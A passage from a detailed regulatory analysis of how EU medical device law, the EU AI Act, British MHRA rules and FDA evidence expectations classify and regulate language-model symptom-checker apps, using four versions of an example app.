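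Even with that correction, the example app would not move to a lower class, because it accepts chest pain. Without the correction, version B fits two lines. It drives management in a critical situation, which gives class IIb, but the situation also carries a risk of death, which gives class III. The stricter line prevails, so a reform meant to lower classes could settle the heart-attack question in favour of class III.

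### Arguments over the proposal

The case for lower classes is strongest for simple products. The Johner Institute argues that patients cannot benefit from devices that never reach the market, and that small companies cannot afford a notified body for software that could do little harm. The Commission also wants notified bodies to check class IIa and IIb devices less. They would examine one representative device for a group of products or a whole portfolio, and could audit some manufacturers only every two years.

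COCIR supports a revision but objects to the distinction between driving and informing. Under the present rule, the distinction rarely determines whether a product needs a notified body, because both columns start at class IIa. Under the new rule it could, so a manufacturer could try to get into class I by describing its product as informing rather than driving. COCIR would use professional oversight instead, arguing that an authority can check whether a qualified person reviews the output and has the power to reject it.

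The main version of that alternative would disadvantage patient-facing symptom checkers. The table compares the results for a user with chest tightness.

| Version and user | Rule 11, read literally | Rule 11, with the matrix | Commission's proposal | COCIR's main version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, patient | III | IIb, arguably III | IIb or III | III |
| C, patient | III | IIb, arguably IIa or III | IIa, IIb or III | III |
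| D, patient | III | IIb, arguably III | IIb or III | III |
| B, nurse | III | IIb, arguably III | IIb or III | IIa |

COCIR also offers a fallback that leaves out class III and would put the patient versions in IIb. Its members largely sell to hospitals, where a professional usually reads the output, so the oversight test suits them. The test is still sensible as long as the nurse really checks the output, and COCIR itself wants authorities to ask whether the oversight is clinically meaningful.

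The main argument against expanding class I is that nobody outside the company would check the added products before sale. Even a seemingly harmless app for rashes could have a user who describes the rash of meningitis, and the maker alone would have decided how the app responds. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement by the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, warns that fewer independent checks would create safety gaps. The association would prefer lighter checks as a reward for makers with a proven record. Its warning could be right even though some of its members earn money as notified bodies.

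### Where the proposal stands

The proposal is not yet law. According to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), member states broadly supported it by June 2026, though several were cautious about the combined effect of so many simplifications. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 8 December 2026, the TÜV-Verband reported that day.

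The European Parliament's public health committee has also adopted its position. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* describes the committee's text as largely keeping the Commission's proposal. The full Parliament was aiming to vote in early 2027, and it must then agree a final text with the Council. Either side could still change Rule 11, so designing a product around the December 2025 wording would be risky.

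A company that applies to a notified body now will have to justify its device's class under the existing rule. If the law changed before the assessment was finished, the company might not have to start again. Under the European Commission's proposal, if the assessment were still pending six months after the revision enters into force, the company and its notified body could agree to finish it under the old text.

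## European Union: what the AI Act adds

A symptom checker's class under Rule 11 also largely determines how the EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, regulates it. The Act's heaviest duties apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. For medical devices, these duties add to those in the Medical Device Regulation, but most makers do not have to meet them until 2 August 2028.

The Act covers software that infers from its input how to generate an output. A question tree that only follows rules written by clinicians probably doesn't meet this definition. A language model clearly does, so all four versions of the example app are AI systems.

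### Two routes to high-risk status

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the safety laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must need a third-party assessment. The Medical Device Regulation is one of those laws. A symptom checker on a phone is itself the product, so whether it is high-risk under Article 6(1) depends only on whether a notified body must assess it.

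MDCG 2025-6, a non-binding set of questions and answers, explains which medical devices count as high-risk under the AI Act. The committee behind the EU's software guidance (MDCG, 2025) issued it jointly with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board. Devices in class IIa, IIb or III are high-risk, while ordinary class I software is not. A device that a hospital builds for its own use under the in-house exemption is not high-risk under Article 6(1) either. The device class determines the AI Act status, but a high-risk label does not move a product into a higher device class.

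The other route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Point 5(d) covers AI that evaluates emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatching police, firefighters and medical aid, "as well as of emergency healthcare patient triage systems" (quoted in EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*). Read literally, the quoted phrase refers to dispatching triage systems, though such systems are not dispatched. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) repeats this reading in a list of covered uses, but then takes the more sensible view that an emergency triage system is itself high-risk if it is not a medical device.

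A company can't avoid the Act's high-risk rules by declaring its emergency triage tool a class I device. According to the draft, Annex III applies to emergency triage whenever Article 6(1) does not. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. A tool that uses someone's health details to estimate how urgently they need care is probably profiling them.

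### What this means for the example app

Versions B, C and D are high-risk under Article 6(1) because each probably needs a notified body. Whether they belong in class IIb or III does not change this, and version C would be high-risk even in class IIa.

Version A is not a device and does not triage anyone, so neither route applies. Its maker still has some transparency duties, which apply whatever a product's device class. The maker must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way.

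Version B is more complicated if the company argues that it is not a device because naming a place of care is logistics. The Commission's draft gives this argument some support. One of its examples of a high-risk system is a chatbot that assesses how severe and urgent people's contacts with emergency mental health services are "without performing clinical assessment or diagnostic functions". The Commission evidently thinks that some triage is not clinical assessment, though it is hard to see how software could judge the severity of a mental health crisis without clinical assessment.

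But the example comes from a list of high-risk systems. If version B fell outside device law on this basis, it could end up in Annex III, where the duties start eight months earlier. The company would avoid a notified body, since makers usually assess such systems themselves. It could also argue that Annex III doesn't apply, because the triage chatbots in the draft are used by an emergency service or a medical institution, while version B is used by a man at home. However, the European Commission places software that schedules medical appointments outside point 5(d) partly because it has nothing to do with life-threatening emergencies, and that reason doesn't apply to version B.

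Whether the nurse variant counts as emergency-call support depends on who answers the phone. The draft classifies real-time decision support for emergency call-takers as high-risk, and suggests that an emergency call means a call to a public answering point, such as a 112 centre. A clinic's own advice line would probably fall outside this category, although version B would still be high-risk there as a device.

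| Product | Likely device status | High-risk under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A, patient | Not a device | No |
| B, C or D, patient | Class IIb, or another class above I | Yes, under Article 6(1) |
| B, patient, if it escaped device law | Not a device | Possibly, under Annex III |
| B, nurse at a 112 centre | Class IIb, arguably III | Yes, under Article 6(1); the use is also in Annex III |
| Class I health app without emergency triage | Class I | No |
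| General chatbot with no health features | Not a device | No |

The general chatbot is not high-risk because its maker has not given it a medical or emergency purpose, which is also why device law does not cover it. More products could fall in the class I row if the EU changes Rule 11. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* points out that new device classes would also change which products count as high-risk. A hay fever app that dropped to class I would no longer need a notified body, and its AI Act duties would end too.

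### Duties beyond device law

Device law already requires risk management, testing and a quality system. MDCG 2025-6 notes that this law does not explicitly address risks specific to AI, and the AI Act adds duties to address them.

| Duty | What the Act adds | An example for version B |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Training, validation and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the maker must examine them for bias | Test messages from older people and from people who write the language badly |
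| Logging | The system must record events automatically throughout its life | A record of which model version told the man what |
| Human oversight | People must be able to oversee the system in use | Clinicians who review conversations and can switch the app off |
| Accuracy and robustness | The maker must declare accuracy figures, and performance must stay consistent | A published under-triage rate, and the same advice when he rewords his message |
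| Transparency | Instructions must explain what the system can do and where it fails | A warning about symptoms that the app handles poorly |

The risk analysis must also cover fundamental rights. If version B gave women milder advice than men for the same chest symptoms, device law would treat this mainly as a safety problem. The AI Act would also treat it as discrimination and require the company to look for it before selling the app.

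Two of these duties are hard to apply to a patient-facing language model. MDCG 2025-6 says training data should represent the intended patients, but the example app's maker rents its model from another company and has probably never seen the training data. If development involves no training, the Act applies the data duties only to test data. A company that only writes prompts could try to rely on this exception, but it is unclear whether the exception applies when another company trained the model.

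Human oversight is easier with the nurse, who can overrule the software before anyone acts on its advice. The man at home can ignore the advice, but he lacks the knowledge to supervise the software. He is also not a "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation or person using an AI system, because the definition excludes personal use. The company therefore has to provide the oversight, and a clinician who reads his conversation the next morning may be too late.

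MDCG 2025-6 reduces paperwork considerably because the maker draws up a single set of technical documentation for both laws. The maker can add the AI Act's elements to its existing quality system, risk analysis and test reports, and the notified body can assess both sets of requirements together. In *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026), Nils Lölfing, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, recommends the same approach, with data governance, robustness and oversight documented in the device file. The combined file must still meet every requirement of both laws, including the AI Act's rules on monitoring and incidents.

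### The dates now in force

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 for Annex III uses and in August 2027 for products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. The delay is now law, though many articles from earlier in the year describe it as provisional.

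| Duties | Date |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | Already in force since August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products under Article 6(1) | 2 August 2028 |

SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* gives the two dates for high-risk systems, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) confirms that the EU did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* reports a short delay, to 2 December 2026, for the duty to mark AI-generated content.

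It is less clear which date applies to a device also used at a 112 centre. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026) notes that some medical devices may fall under Annex III, which would make the date December 2027. The Commission's draft applies Annex III only to systems outside Article 6(1), which suggests August 2028. A cautious manufacturer would plan for December 2027.

A high-risk system that goes on sale before the Act's high-risk duties apply to it does not have to comply unless its maker significantly changes the design afterwards. A company could launch version B in July 2028 and avoid the duties, but probably not for long, because suppliers retire old foundation models and moving to a new one may well count as a significant change.

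The Commission published draft classification guidelines on 19 May 2026, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) predicted a final version by the end of the year. None seems to have appeared by early December, so the reading of Annex III above could still change.

### What the supplier of the foundation model owes

The Act also places duties directly on suppliers of general-purpose models, wherever they are based (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An American company that offers its model in the EU therefore has to comply.

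Article 53 requires a language model's supplier to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. Under Annex XII, this information must include at least the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. The supplier must also publish a summary of the training content and keep more detailed documentation for the authorities. Suppliers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce "systemic" risks, which are dangers to society at large and have little to do with whether a model recognises a condition such as angina.

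This information gives the example app's maker a reasonable start. The acceptable-use policy is worth reading first, because it may forbid medical uses. The description of the training data could help with the data section of the technical file. But the minimum list does not include error rates for symptom messages or advance notice of updates that make the model less cautious, and suppliers can withhold trade secrets.

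Article 25(4) should help more. It requires the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. However, it is one of the high-risk rules, which apply to devices only from August 2028. Until then, a device maker has to ask for a fixed model version and advance notice of changes in an ordinary contract. A small company will also have little power to negotiate generous terms with a much larger supplier.

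If the company downloads an open-weight model and runs it itself, nobody else can change its copy, which solves the update problem. But the company may get even less information about the model, because the Act exempts many free and open-source models from the documentation duty.

### The dispute over double regulation

Device makers have argued for years that one safety law is enough. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, gives the example of AI software that detects cancer in pathology samples. Device law already requires the software's maker to prove clinical validity and monitor the product, and MedTech Europe thinks a separate AI assessment would repeat this work "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check."

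In March 2026 the European Parliament largely agreed, voting to move the product laws, including medical device law, from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but they apply to products in Section B, such as cars, only once legislators or the Commission write them into the product's own rules.

Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines, argued in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that medical AI would keep its high-risk label but "no longer be subject to meaningful high-risk obligations". It also rejected copying the requirements into device law as a way to close the gap.

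MedTech Europe reports that the Council insisted on keeping both sets of requirements, and the Council's position prevailed over Parliament's in the Omnibus. Machinery got a full exemption, but for medical devices the Commission can only limit AI Act requirements where device law already imposes similar ones. Mondaq says the Commission would do this through implementing acts, while Eglovitch says it would use delegated acts. Either way, a maker has to follow both laws until the Commission adopts such an act.

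The revision of the Medical Device Regulation has reopened the question of how the AI Act should apply to medical devices. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would also amend the AI Act's Annex I, according to its full title as given in an opinion by the European Economic and Social Committee (2026). Sebastian Fischer of TÜV SÜD, a notified body, told the conference that Al-Faruque covered that device law would take precedence and the AI requirements would effectively move into it. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned against this "sector exit" in September. TÜV-Verband again criticised lower safety requirements for AI after the Council adopted its position. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote in December, though this may have meant the health committee rather than the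 full Parliament.

The industry's argument about procedure is weaker than it looks, because MDCG 2025-6 already allows one file and one assessment. Its argument about cost is stronger, because a small company still has to compare two sets of requirements on risk management and data, and technical standards for the AI Act were unfinished when MDCG issued its guidance. The extra safety may indeed be small for pathology software that does one fixed job.

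The added duties are more useful for a symptom checker that runs on a language model. If the man dies after version B tells him to rest, investigators need to know which model answered and what he typed, and automatic logs would record both. A logging duty in device law would work just as well, provided the EU added it before the AI Act's version stopped applying. Article 25(4), which gives the app's maker a right to a written agreement with the model's supplier, would be harder to move because device law mainly binds manufacturers, importers and distributors. Unless the revision added an equivalent, the maker would lose that right, though it would still get the general documentation under Article 53.

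## United Kingdom: risk class and route to market

Great Britain classifies medical devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which still rely on the rules of a 1993 EU directive that the EU has since replaced. Rule 11 and the AI Act do not apply there. The classes have the same names as in the EU, but a symptom checker is unlikely to be placed above class IIa, and many can stay in class I, where the maker declares its own compliance.

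### The test for direct diagnosis

The MHRA's class rule for symptom checkers is in an appendix to its software guidance, *Medical device stand-alone software including apps*. A symptom checker that qualifies as a device is in class I unless the MHRA would consider it to "allow direct diagnosis", a phrase from the 1993 directive. In that case it is in class IIa, and an approved body has to assess it before sale. Software allows direct diagnosis if it meets any one of these criteria:

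1. It provides the diagnosis by itself.
2. It provides decisive information for making a diagnosis.
3. Its maker claims that it can do a clinician's diagnostic work or support a clinician in doing it.

The MHRA adds that for lay users an indicative diagnosis may be enough, presumably because a patient is more likely than a doctor to take a suggested condition as the answer rather than as one possibility among several.

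Version B of the example app would be in class I, if it is a device at all. The MHRA considers it unlikely to be a device as long as it only signposts. If the company added a red banner marking the man's symptoms as serious, the app might become a device, but it would still name no disease, and a doctor would still have to find out what is wrong with him. The company's marketing could raise the class if it advertised that the app "assesses you like an A&E doctor", because that would be a claim that the app does a clinician's diagnostic work.

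Version C is probably in class IIa, because its reader is a worried man at home, and a list with angina or a heart attack at the top looks a lot like an indicative diagnosis. The company could argue that its list is never decisive, because nobody can diagnose a heart attack from a typed message without an ECG and a blood test. That would be a fairly good argument if the reader were a cardiologist.

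Version D is the oddest case, because the test concerns only diagnosis, not treatment. Telling the man to take an antacid implies that he has reflux, so an assessor could treat the advice as an indicative diagnosis and put the app in class IIa. The company could avoid this by having the app ask which condition a doctor has already diagnosed before suggesting a medicine and a dose. The app would then be in class I under the wording of the appendix, because it would diagnose nothing, and the company could sell advice on doses without any outside review.

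The stricter reading for lay users doesn't apply to the nurse variant of version C. However, the obvious way to sell it is as a tool that helps nurses work out what is wrong with a caller, and that claim meets the third criterion if diagnosing callers is part of the nurse's job.

| Version and user | Great Britain | European Union, with the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| B, patient, signposting only | Unlikely to be a device | IIb, arguably III |
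| B, patient, with a severity warning | Probably I | IIb, arguably III |
| C, patient | Probably IIa | IIb, arguably IIa or III |
| D, patient | IIa, or I if a doctor has already made the diagnosis | IIb, arguably III |
| B, nurse | Probably I, if it is a device | IIb, arguably III |
| C, nurse | IIa if the maker claims to support diagnosis | IIb, arguably IIa or III |

The two systems differ mainly because the British test does not consider severity. In the EU, an app that accepts messages about chest pain moves up to the row for critical situations. In Great Britain, an app that handles heart attacks can be in the same class as one that handles itchy skin. The EU's Regulation defines direct diagnosis in nearly the same way, but Rule 11 does not use that definition.

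One advantage of the British rule is that a small company can predict its product's class from what the product displays and how it is advertised, without guessing how an assessor will interpret a matrix. Makers of Class I products must also monitor them and report serious incidents. But the rule is most lenient with version B, despite the danger of under-triage.

### What a class I maker has to do

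The manufacturer of a class I device still has to meet the Regulations' requirements on safety, risk management and clinical evidence, but nobody outside the company reads the technical file before the product goes on sale.

The file starts with an intended purpose statement. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Developers guidance*, a collection of advice from British health regulators, lists four elements: the device's structure and function, the population it is for, who will use it, and where they will use it. For version B with the severity warning, the statement might describe software that turns typed symptoms into a recommended place of care for adults in Great Britain, who use it themselves on a phone at home. The statement largely determines the class, so a company that writes "helps users understand what may be causing their symptoms" gives the MHRA a reason to put its product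 in class IIa.

The company also has to recheck the device's class whenever it changes the intended use, the functions or the setting. This is easy to overlook with a language model. If version B starts naming likely causes after a model update, the company may be selling a class IIa device with class I paperwork. According to the guidance, misclassification can lead to compliance action, which may delay a product or stop its sale.

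### UKCA, CE and Northern Ireland

A device can be sold in Great Britain with either the British UKCA mark or the EU's CE mark. For the UKCA mark, the device's risk class determines whether the maker needs a certificate from an approved body. A maker using the CE mark relies on compliance with EU rules, and no British body repeats the assessment. In both cases the maker registers the device with the MHRA, and a maker based abroad must appoint a responsible person in the UK.

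The CE route is temporary under current law. The MHRA's February 2026 consultation document, *Medical devices regulations*, gives June 2030 as the latest date for accepting CE-marked devices, or June 2028 for those that still rely on the EU's older directives.

The government now wants to drop the 2030 limit. On 21 October 2026 the MHRA announced that Great Britain would accept CE-marked devices indefinitely if they meet the EU's current Regulation. Ross Law (2026) reported in *UK government confirms indefinite EU CE mark recognition* that the decision effectively shelves the plan to require a separate British mark by 2030. InnoScot Health, a Scottish body that supports healthcare innovation, says in *Indefinite recognition of CE-marked devices* that around 90% of devices will avoid dual approval.

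The UK's plan to recognise eligible CE-marked devices indefinitely still needs legislation and parliamentary approval, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026), so headlines saying that the UK "confirms" the change are a little premature. A company launching in 2027 can use its CE mark either way, but it cannot yet count on the mark being valid in Great Britain in 2035.

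A UKCA mark alone is still not enough in Northern Ireland, where devices need a CE mark, according to Covington's *UK MHRA announces consultation on the indefinite recognition* (2026).

### A product in class I in Great Britain and class IIa in the EU

Suppose the company also makes an app for people who already know they have hay fever. The app grades their symptoms as mild, moderate or severe and tells them whether to see a pharmacist or a GP. In Great Britain, the grading may make the app a device and, if so, it is in class I because it doesn't diagnose anything. In the EU, the app is in class IIa because it guides the treatment of a non-serious condition.

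The company can write its technical file, sign the declaration of conformity, register with the MHRA and start selling in England, Scotland and Wales, but it needs certification from a notified body before it can offer the app in Northern Ireland or the Republic of Ireland. App stores generally treat the United Kingdom as a single country, so the company has to find its own way to exclude users in Northern Ireland or wait for the certificate before launching anywhere in the UK.

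Once the manufacturer has the certificate, it can use the CE mark in all four UK nations and no longer needs the UKCA mark. It can't use the CE mark sooner by declaring the app class I under EU rules as well, because Rule 11 puts the app in class IIa and a wrongly classified product isn't entitled to the CE mark.

Two hay fever apps on sale in Manchester could therefore have had very different checks. A notified body might have reviewed one because its maker also sells in Germany, while the other's maker checked its own work. Indefinite recognition of CE marks would make this difference permanent unless the British classes also change. For a buyer, a CE certificate in class IIa is better evidence of outside review than a UKCA mark in class I, although many people would probably assume the British mark is stricter.

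### Planned changes to the law

Since 2022 the government has intended to bring British software classes closer to the IMDRF's risk categories, which would take many products out of class I, but progress has been slow. The MHRA published draft regulations on pre-market requirements in May 2026, and Zenopa's *MHRA Consults on New UK Medical Device Regulations* (2026) gives 19 June as the deadline for comments. The draft is not binding until it becomes law, but its software section is worth reading for any company planning the next few years of a class I symptom checker.

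The draft may not settle how language models are classified, because the 2027 consultation on AI devices is still to come. A developer's product could therefore change class once under the general reform and again under the AI reform.

The MHRA also wants to rely more on decisions by foreign regulators, including those of Australia, Canada and the United States. When it announced the policy in 2025, it said that the UKCA route would concentrate on innovative products that are new to the world market, including AI. In a blog post that August, the MHRA (2025) wrote that new legislation would introduce the reliance routes, which would cover software that meets British equivalence requirements.

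Reliance would not help version B much. The FDA probably tolerates such a product without reviewing it, so there is no American decision for the MHRA to rely on. Version C would benefit if the FDA granted its De Novo request, since the company could reuse that decision instead of starting again with an approved body.

An impact assessment in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) papers, published on 9 September, covers proposed changes to the licensing regime for devices. Like the draft regulations, the bill may create new duties but does not impose any yet.

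### The National Commission on class I and staged authorisation

The National Commission, whose 44 recommendations the government accepted in October, criticised the class rule. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports its finding that many makers of AI products self-declare them as class I, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the risks and benefits to patients. Some of these products may need more oversight than self-registration before use. The Commission wants a new classification system that addresses the "known limitations" of self-declared class I but remains proportionate for products that really are low-risk.

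This probably puts any version of the example app that handles chest pain in a higher class. The hay fever app could reasonably stay in its current class. The Commission also wants a clearer legal definition of a medical device, which could end the exception for software that only signposts.

The Independent Commission's best-known proposal is staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new AI model would first be used under close supervision and tight limits, and would get fuller authorisation only after it proved safe in practice. HTN adds that the first stage could involve healthcare providers that can demonstrate they are ready for AI, with extra risk controls and evidence gathering.

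This suits the nurse variant well. One advice line could use the nurse variant for six months, with a senior nurse reviewing every call, and the company could then apply for wider use with real data on under-triage. The patient versions fit less well because no provider supervises someone who downloads an app at home. The NHS could offer the app to patients of a few GP practices that agreed to follow up each conversation, but that business would be very different from selling to the public through an app store.

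The government has accepted all 44 recommendations, but on this point it has committed only to exploring staged authorisation pathways, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026). No company can apply for such an authorisation yet.

### Safety information, penalties and general chatbots

The Commission also recommends letting anyone look up safety information about a particular AI device, including adverse incidents, as they already can for reported side effects of medicines through an MHRA public tool. Someone choosing between two symptom checkers could then check for reports that either had told people having heart attacks to rest at home. Raw report counts would need careful presentation, since an app with a million users will collect more reports than an equally safe one with a thousand. HTN reports a related recommendation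 to improve the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and professionals report problems with medicines and devices.

The Commission wants the MHRA to have stronger powers against manufacturers that break the rules, including financial penalties. Fines could matter a good deal for class I devices, because nobody checks the manufacturer's declaration before sale and the main reason to fill it in honestly is to avoid the consequences of a false one.

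None of this would apply to version B or to general-purpose chatbots while they remain outside device law. The MHRA does not mention these chatbots in its announcement of the report. The Commission's work on the definition of a device is the part most likely to affect them, unless the new definition still depends on the maker's stated purpose.

### Public support and its conditions

HTN reports that 73% of respondents to the Commission disagreed that the present rules were sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 61% thought the requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient. People who answer a regulator's questions about AI are not typical of the public, so these figures reflect the views of those who follow the subject. The Health Foundation, a charity, held workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Participants ranked accuracy first and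 treated human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. A symptom checker for patients at home can hardly meet that condition.

The reactions the MHRA published with the report are all favourable, though Jennifer Dixon, the Health Foundation's chief executive, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to use AI safely. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge programme ai@cam, is also supportive but gives a sharper warning about human oversight, that a person can remain nominally responsible for a decision the system has in practice already made. The Airlock workshop raised a similar concern about clinicians who stop checking. Cambridge has a stake in the Commission's work, since one of its professors, Neil Lawrence, chaired the Commission's technology group.

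HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), a statement from England's health safety investigator, stresses clear accountability and welcomes the recommendation that the MHRA give makers guidance on human factors, meaning how people use a product. A symptom checker that gives correct advice in testing could still fail if users don't understand that "urgent" means today.

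### What the NHS asks for before it buys

A UKCA or CE mark allows a company to sell, but an NHS organisation will usually ask for more before it buys. The AI and Digital Regulations Service guidance covers the main additional requirements:

- the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, a checklist that includes clinical safety, data protection, cybersecurity and ease of use
- the NHS clinical risk management standards, under which the maker documents hazards and how it controls them
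- evidence of benefit compared with current practice, for which the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes a framework

A company that runs an advice service itself may also have to register with the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health providers in England. The NHS checks apply to more than medical devices. They could be the only outside review version B gets in Great Britain, and the company can avoid them by selling directly to the public.

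The NHS uses chatbots for some early assessment. Limbic Access, a chatbot through which people refer themselves to NHS talking therapies, received a class IIa UKCA certificate in early 2023. The chatbot collects symptoms and supports the clinician who makes the assessment, which fits the third criterion for direct diagnosis. The certificate predates most language-model products, so it is weak evidence of how an approved body would treat such a product today.

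An NHS buyer considering a language-model triage tool should ask the supplier for the intended purpose statement and the declaration of conformity. If the supplier claims class IIa, the buyer should also ask for the approved body's certificate. A supplier that claims class I for a tool that shows patients a ranked list of conditions should be able to explain why the list is not an indicative diagnosis.

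## The evidence regulators ask for before sale

None of the three regimes sets a maximum rate of missed emergencies for a symptom checker. The laws set general standards, and the maker proposes its own tests, error limits and sample sizes. If a reviewer reads the file before sale, the maker has to defend those choices.

### What the law requires now

In the United States, an applicant using the 510(k) route has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to its predicate. Non-clinical tests are often enough, as they were for UpDoc. An applicant for De Novo classification or premarket approval instead has to give a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Under the FDA's regulations, a device is safe if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks, and effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the people it is for. The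 evidence can range from controlled trials to well-documented case histories, but unsupported opinions don't count.

The FDA has asked for a good deal of evidence when software makes a medical judgement alone. In 2018 it granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting them. The maker tested the software on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without. If the FDA ever requires a submission for version B of the example app, which recommends a place of care, its maker would probably need evidence closer to IDx-DR's than to UpDoc's.

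Developers also have less official guidance than before. In 2017 the FDA adopted the International Medical Device Regulators Forum's guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, but it withdrew that guidance in January 2026. The withdrawal changed no legal standard, but it removed the agency's most direct explanation of how to organise clinical evidence for such a product. The FDA also issued draft guidance in 2025 on submissions for AI-enabled devices, with a section on performance validation, but marked it "not for implementation".

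The European Union still uses the approach that the FDA withdrew. The Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance on clinical evaluation of software, MDCG 2020-1, divides the evidence into three parts.

| Part | What the maker has to show | For version B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid clinical association | Medical knowledge links the output to the patient's condition | Guidelines support emergency care for this pattern of symptoms |
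| Technical performance | The software produces the intended output accurately and reliably from its input | The app gives the right advice for test messages, and gives it again when asked again |
| Clinical performance | The output is clinically relevant when the intended users have it | Real users get advice that suits their condition and can act on it |

The maker of a question tree can easily provide the first part, because it can cite a guideline for every branch. A language model has no branches, so its maker can cite guidelines that support the answers it wants the model to give, but can't show that the model followed them to reach an answer. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the other two parts, which require testing.

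The Medical Device Regulation lets a company use another product's clinical data instead if the two devices are equivalent. The comparison covers software algorithms as well as clinical use, so data from a question tree will not easily transfer to a language model. A company can also argue that clinical data are not appropriate for its device and rely on other tests, but a notified body has little reason to accept this for version B, whose benefit depends entirely on what patients do with its advice.

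Great Britain still applies the clinical evaluation rules of the 1993 directive, under which the maker critically reviews published studies, runs its own clinical investigation, or does both. For a class I product, nobody outside the company checks the result before sale. If version B only signposts and so stays outside device law, the law requires no clinical evidence for it.

An NHS buyer can still ask for evidence. The 2022 version of NICE's evidence standards framework contains 21 standards and sorts products into three tiers by what they do. Version B would probably be in the top tier, which includes products that guide clinical decisions. NICE wants evidence that a product improves on existing care in a setting like the NHS, which is a different test from a regulator's. An app could be safe enough to sell but no better than the NHS's 111 advice service, and a buyer would then have no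 reason to pay for it.

### Examining software like a doctor

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper covers testing in much more detail than any of these rules, but it is not policy. Covington reads it as setting no separate evidence standard for generative AI. The agency describes ways to meet the existing standard when the range of possible inputs is too large to test in the usual way.

The FDA describes a competency-based approach for software, modeled on how medicine assesses doctors. Medical students take exams that sample their knowledge rather than cover every patient they might meet, and then work under supervision. Software would first go through benchmarking, which means running large numbers of standard tests without patients, and then "clinical confirmation" in more realistic conditions.

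The exam would test the finished product. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency as saying the test subject is the device "as configured and intended to be deployed for real-world use", not the foundation model alone. The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists prompts, retrieval, guardrails, workflow and the user interface among the things that can change performance. Suppose the example app saves money by sending the model only the last five messages of a conversation. The model might recognise heart attacks perfectly in the supplier's tests but miss this man's because he mentioned his chest six messages ago.

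For the same reason, a foundation model's high score on a medical licensing exam is weak evidence for version B. Public tests are also weak evidence because their questions may have been in the model's training data. Innolitics reports that the FDA also worries about public tests that are too easy to separate good products from better ones, or that represent patients poorly. One remedy under discussion is for qualified third parties to keep secret test sets. This would also let reviewers compare scores between companies, though a company that took the same test many times would gradually learn what was in it.

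### The ten benchmark elements

The FDA would choose from ten elements based on a product's intended use and risk. The examples in the table are for version B and do not come from the FDA.

| Element | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies and escalating | The man mentions pain in his jaw only in his fourth message |
| Keeping to the product's scope | He asks how much aspirin to take |
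| Calibration and deferral | He types only "I feel odd" |
| Clinical knowledge | A pregnant woman reports a severe headache |
| Gathering information | The app should ask about breathlessness before giving mild advice |
| Quantities and measurements | A user reports a pulse of 410 |
| Communication | A user who reads poorly has to understand that "urgent" means now |
| Robustness and repeatability | The same complaint arrives 30 times, then in different words |
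| Performance in subgroups | Women, older people and dialect speakers report the same illness |
| Agentic skills | The app can call an ambulance itself (not a feature of version B) |

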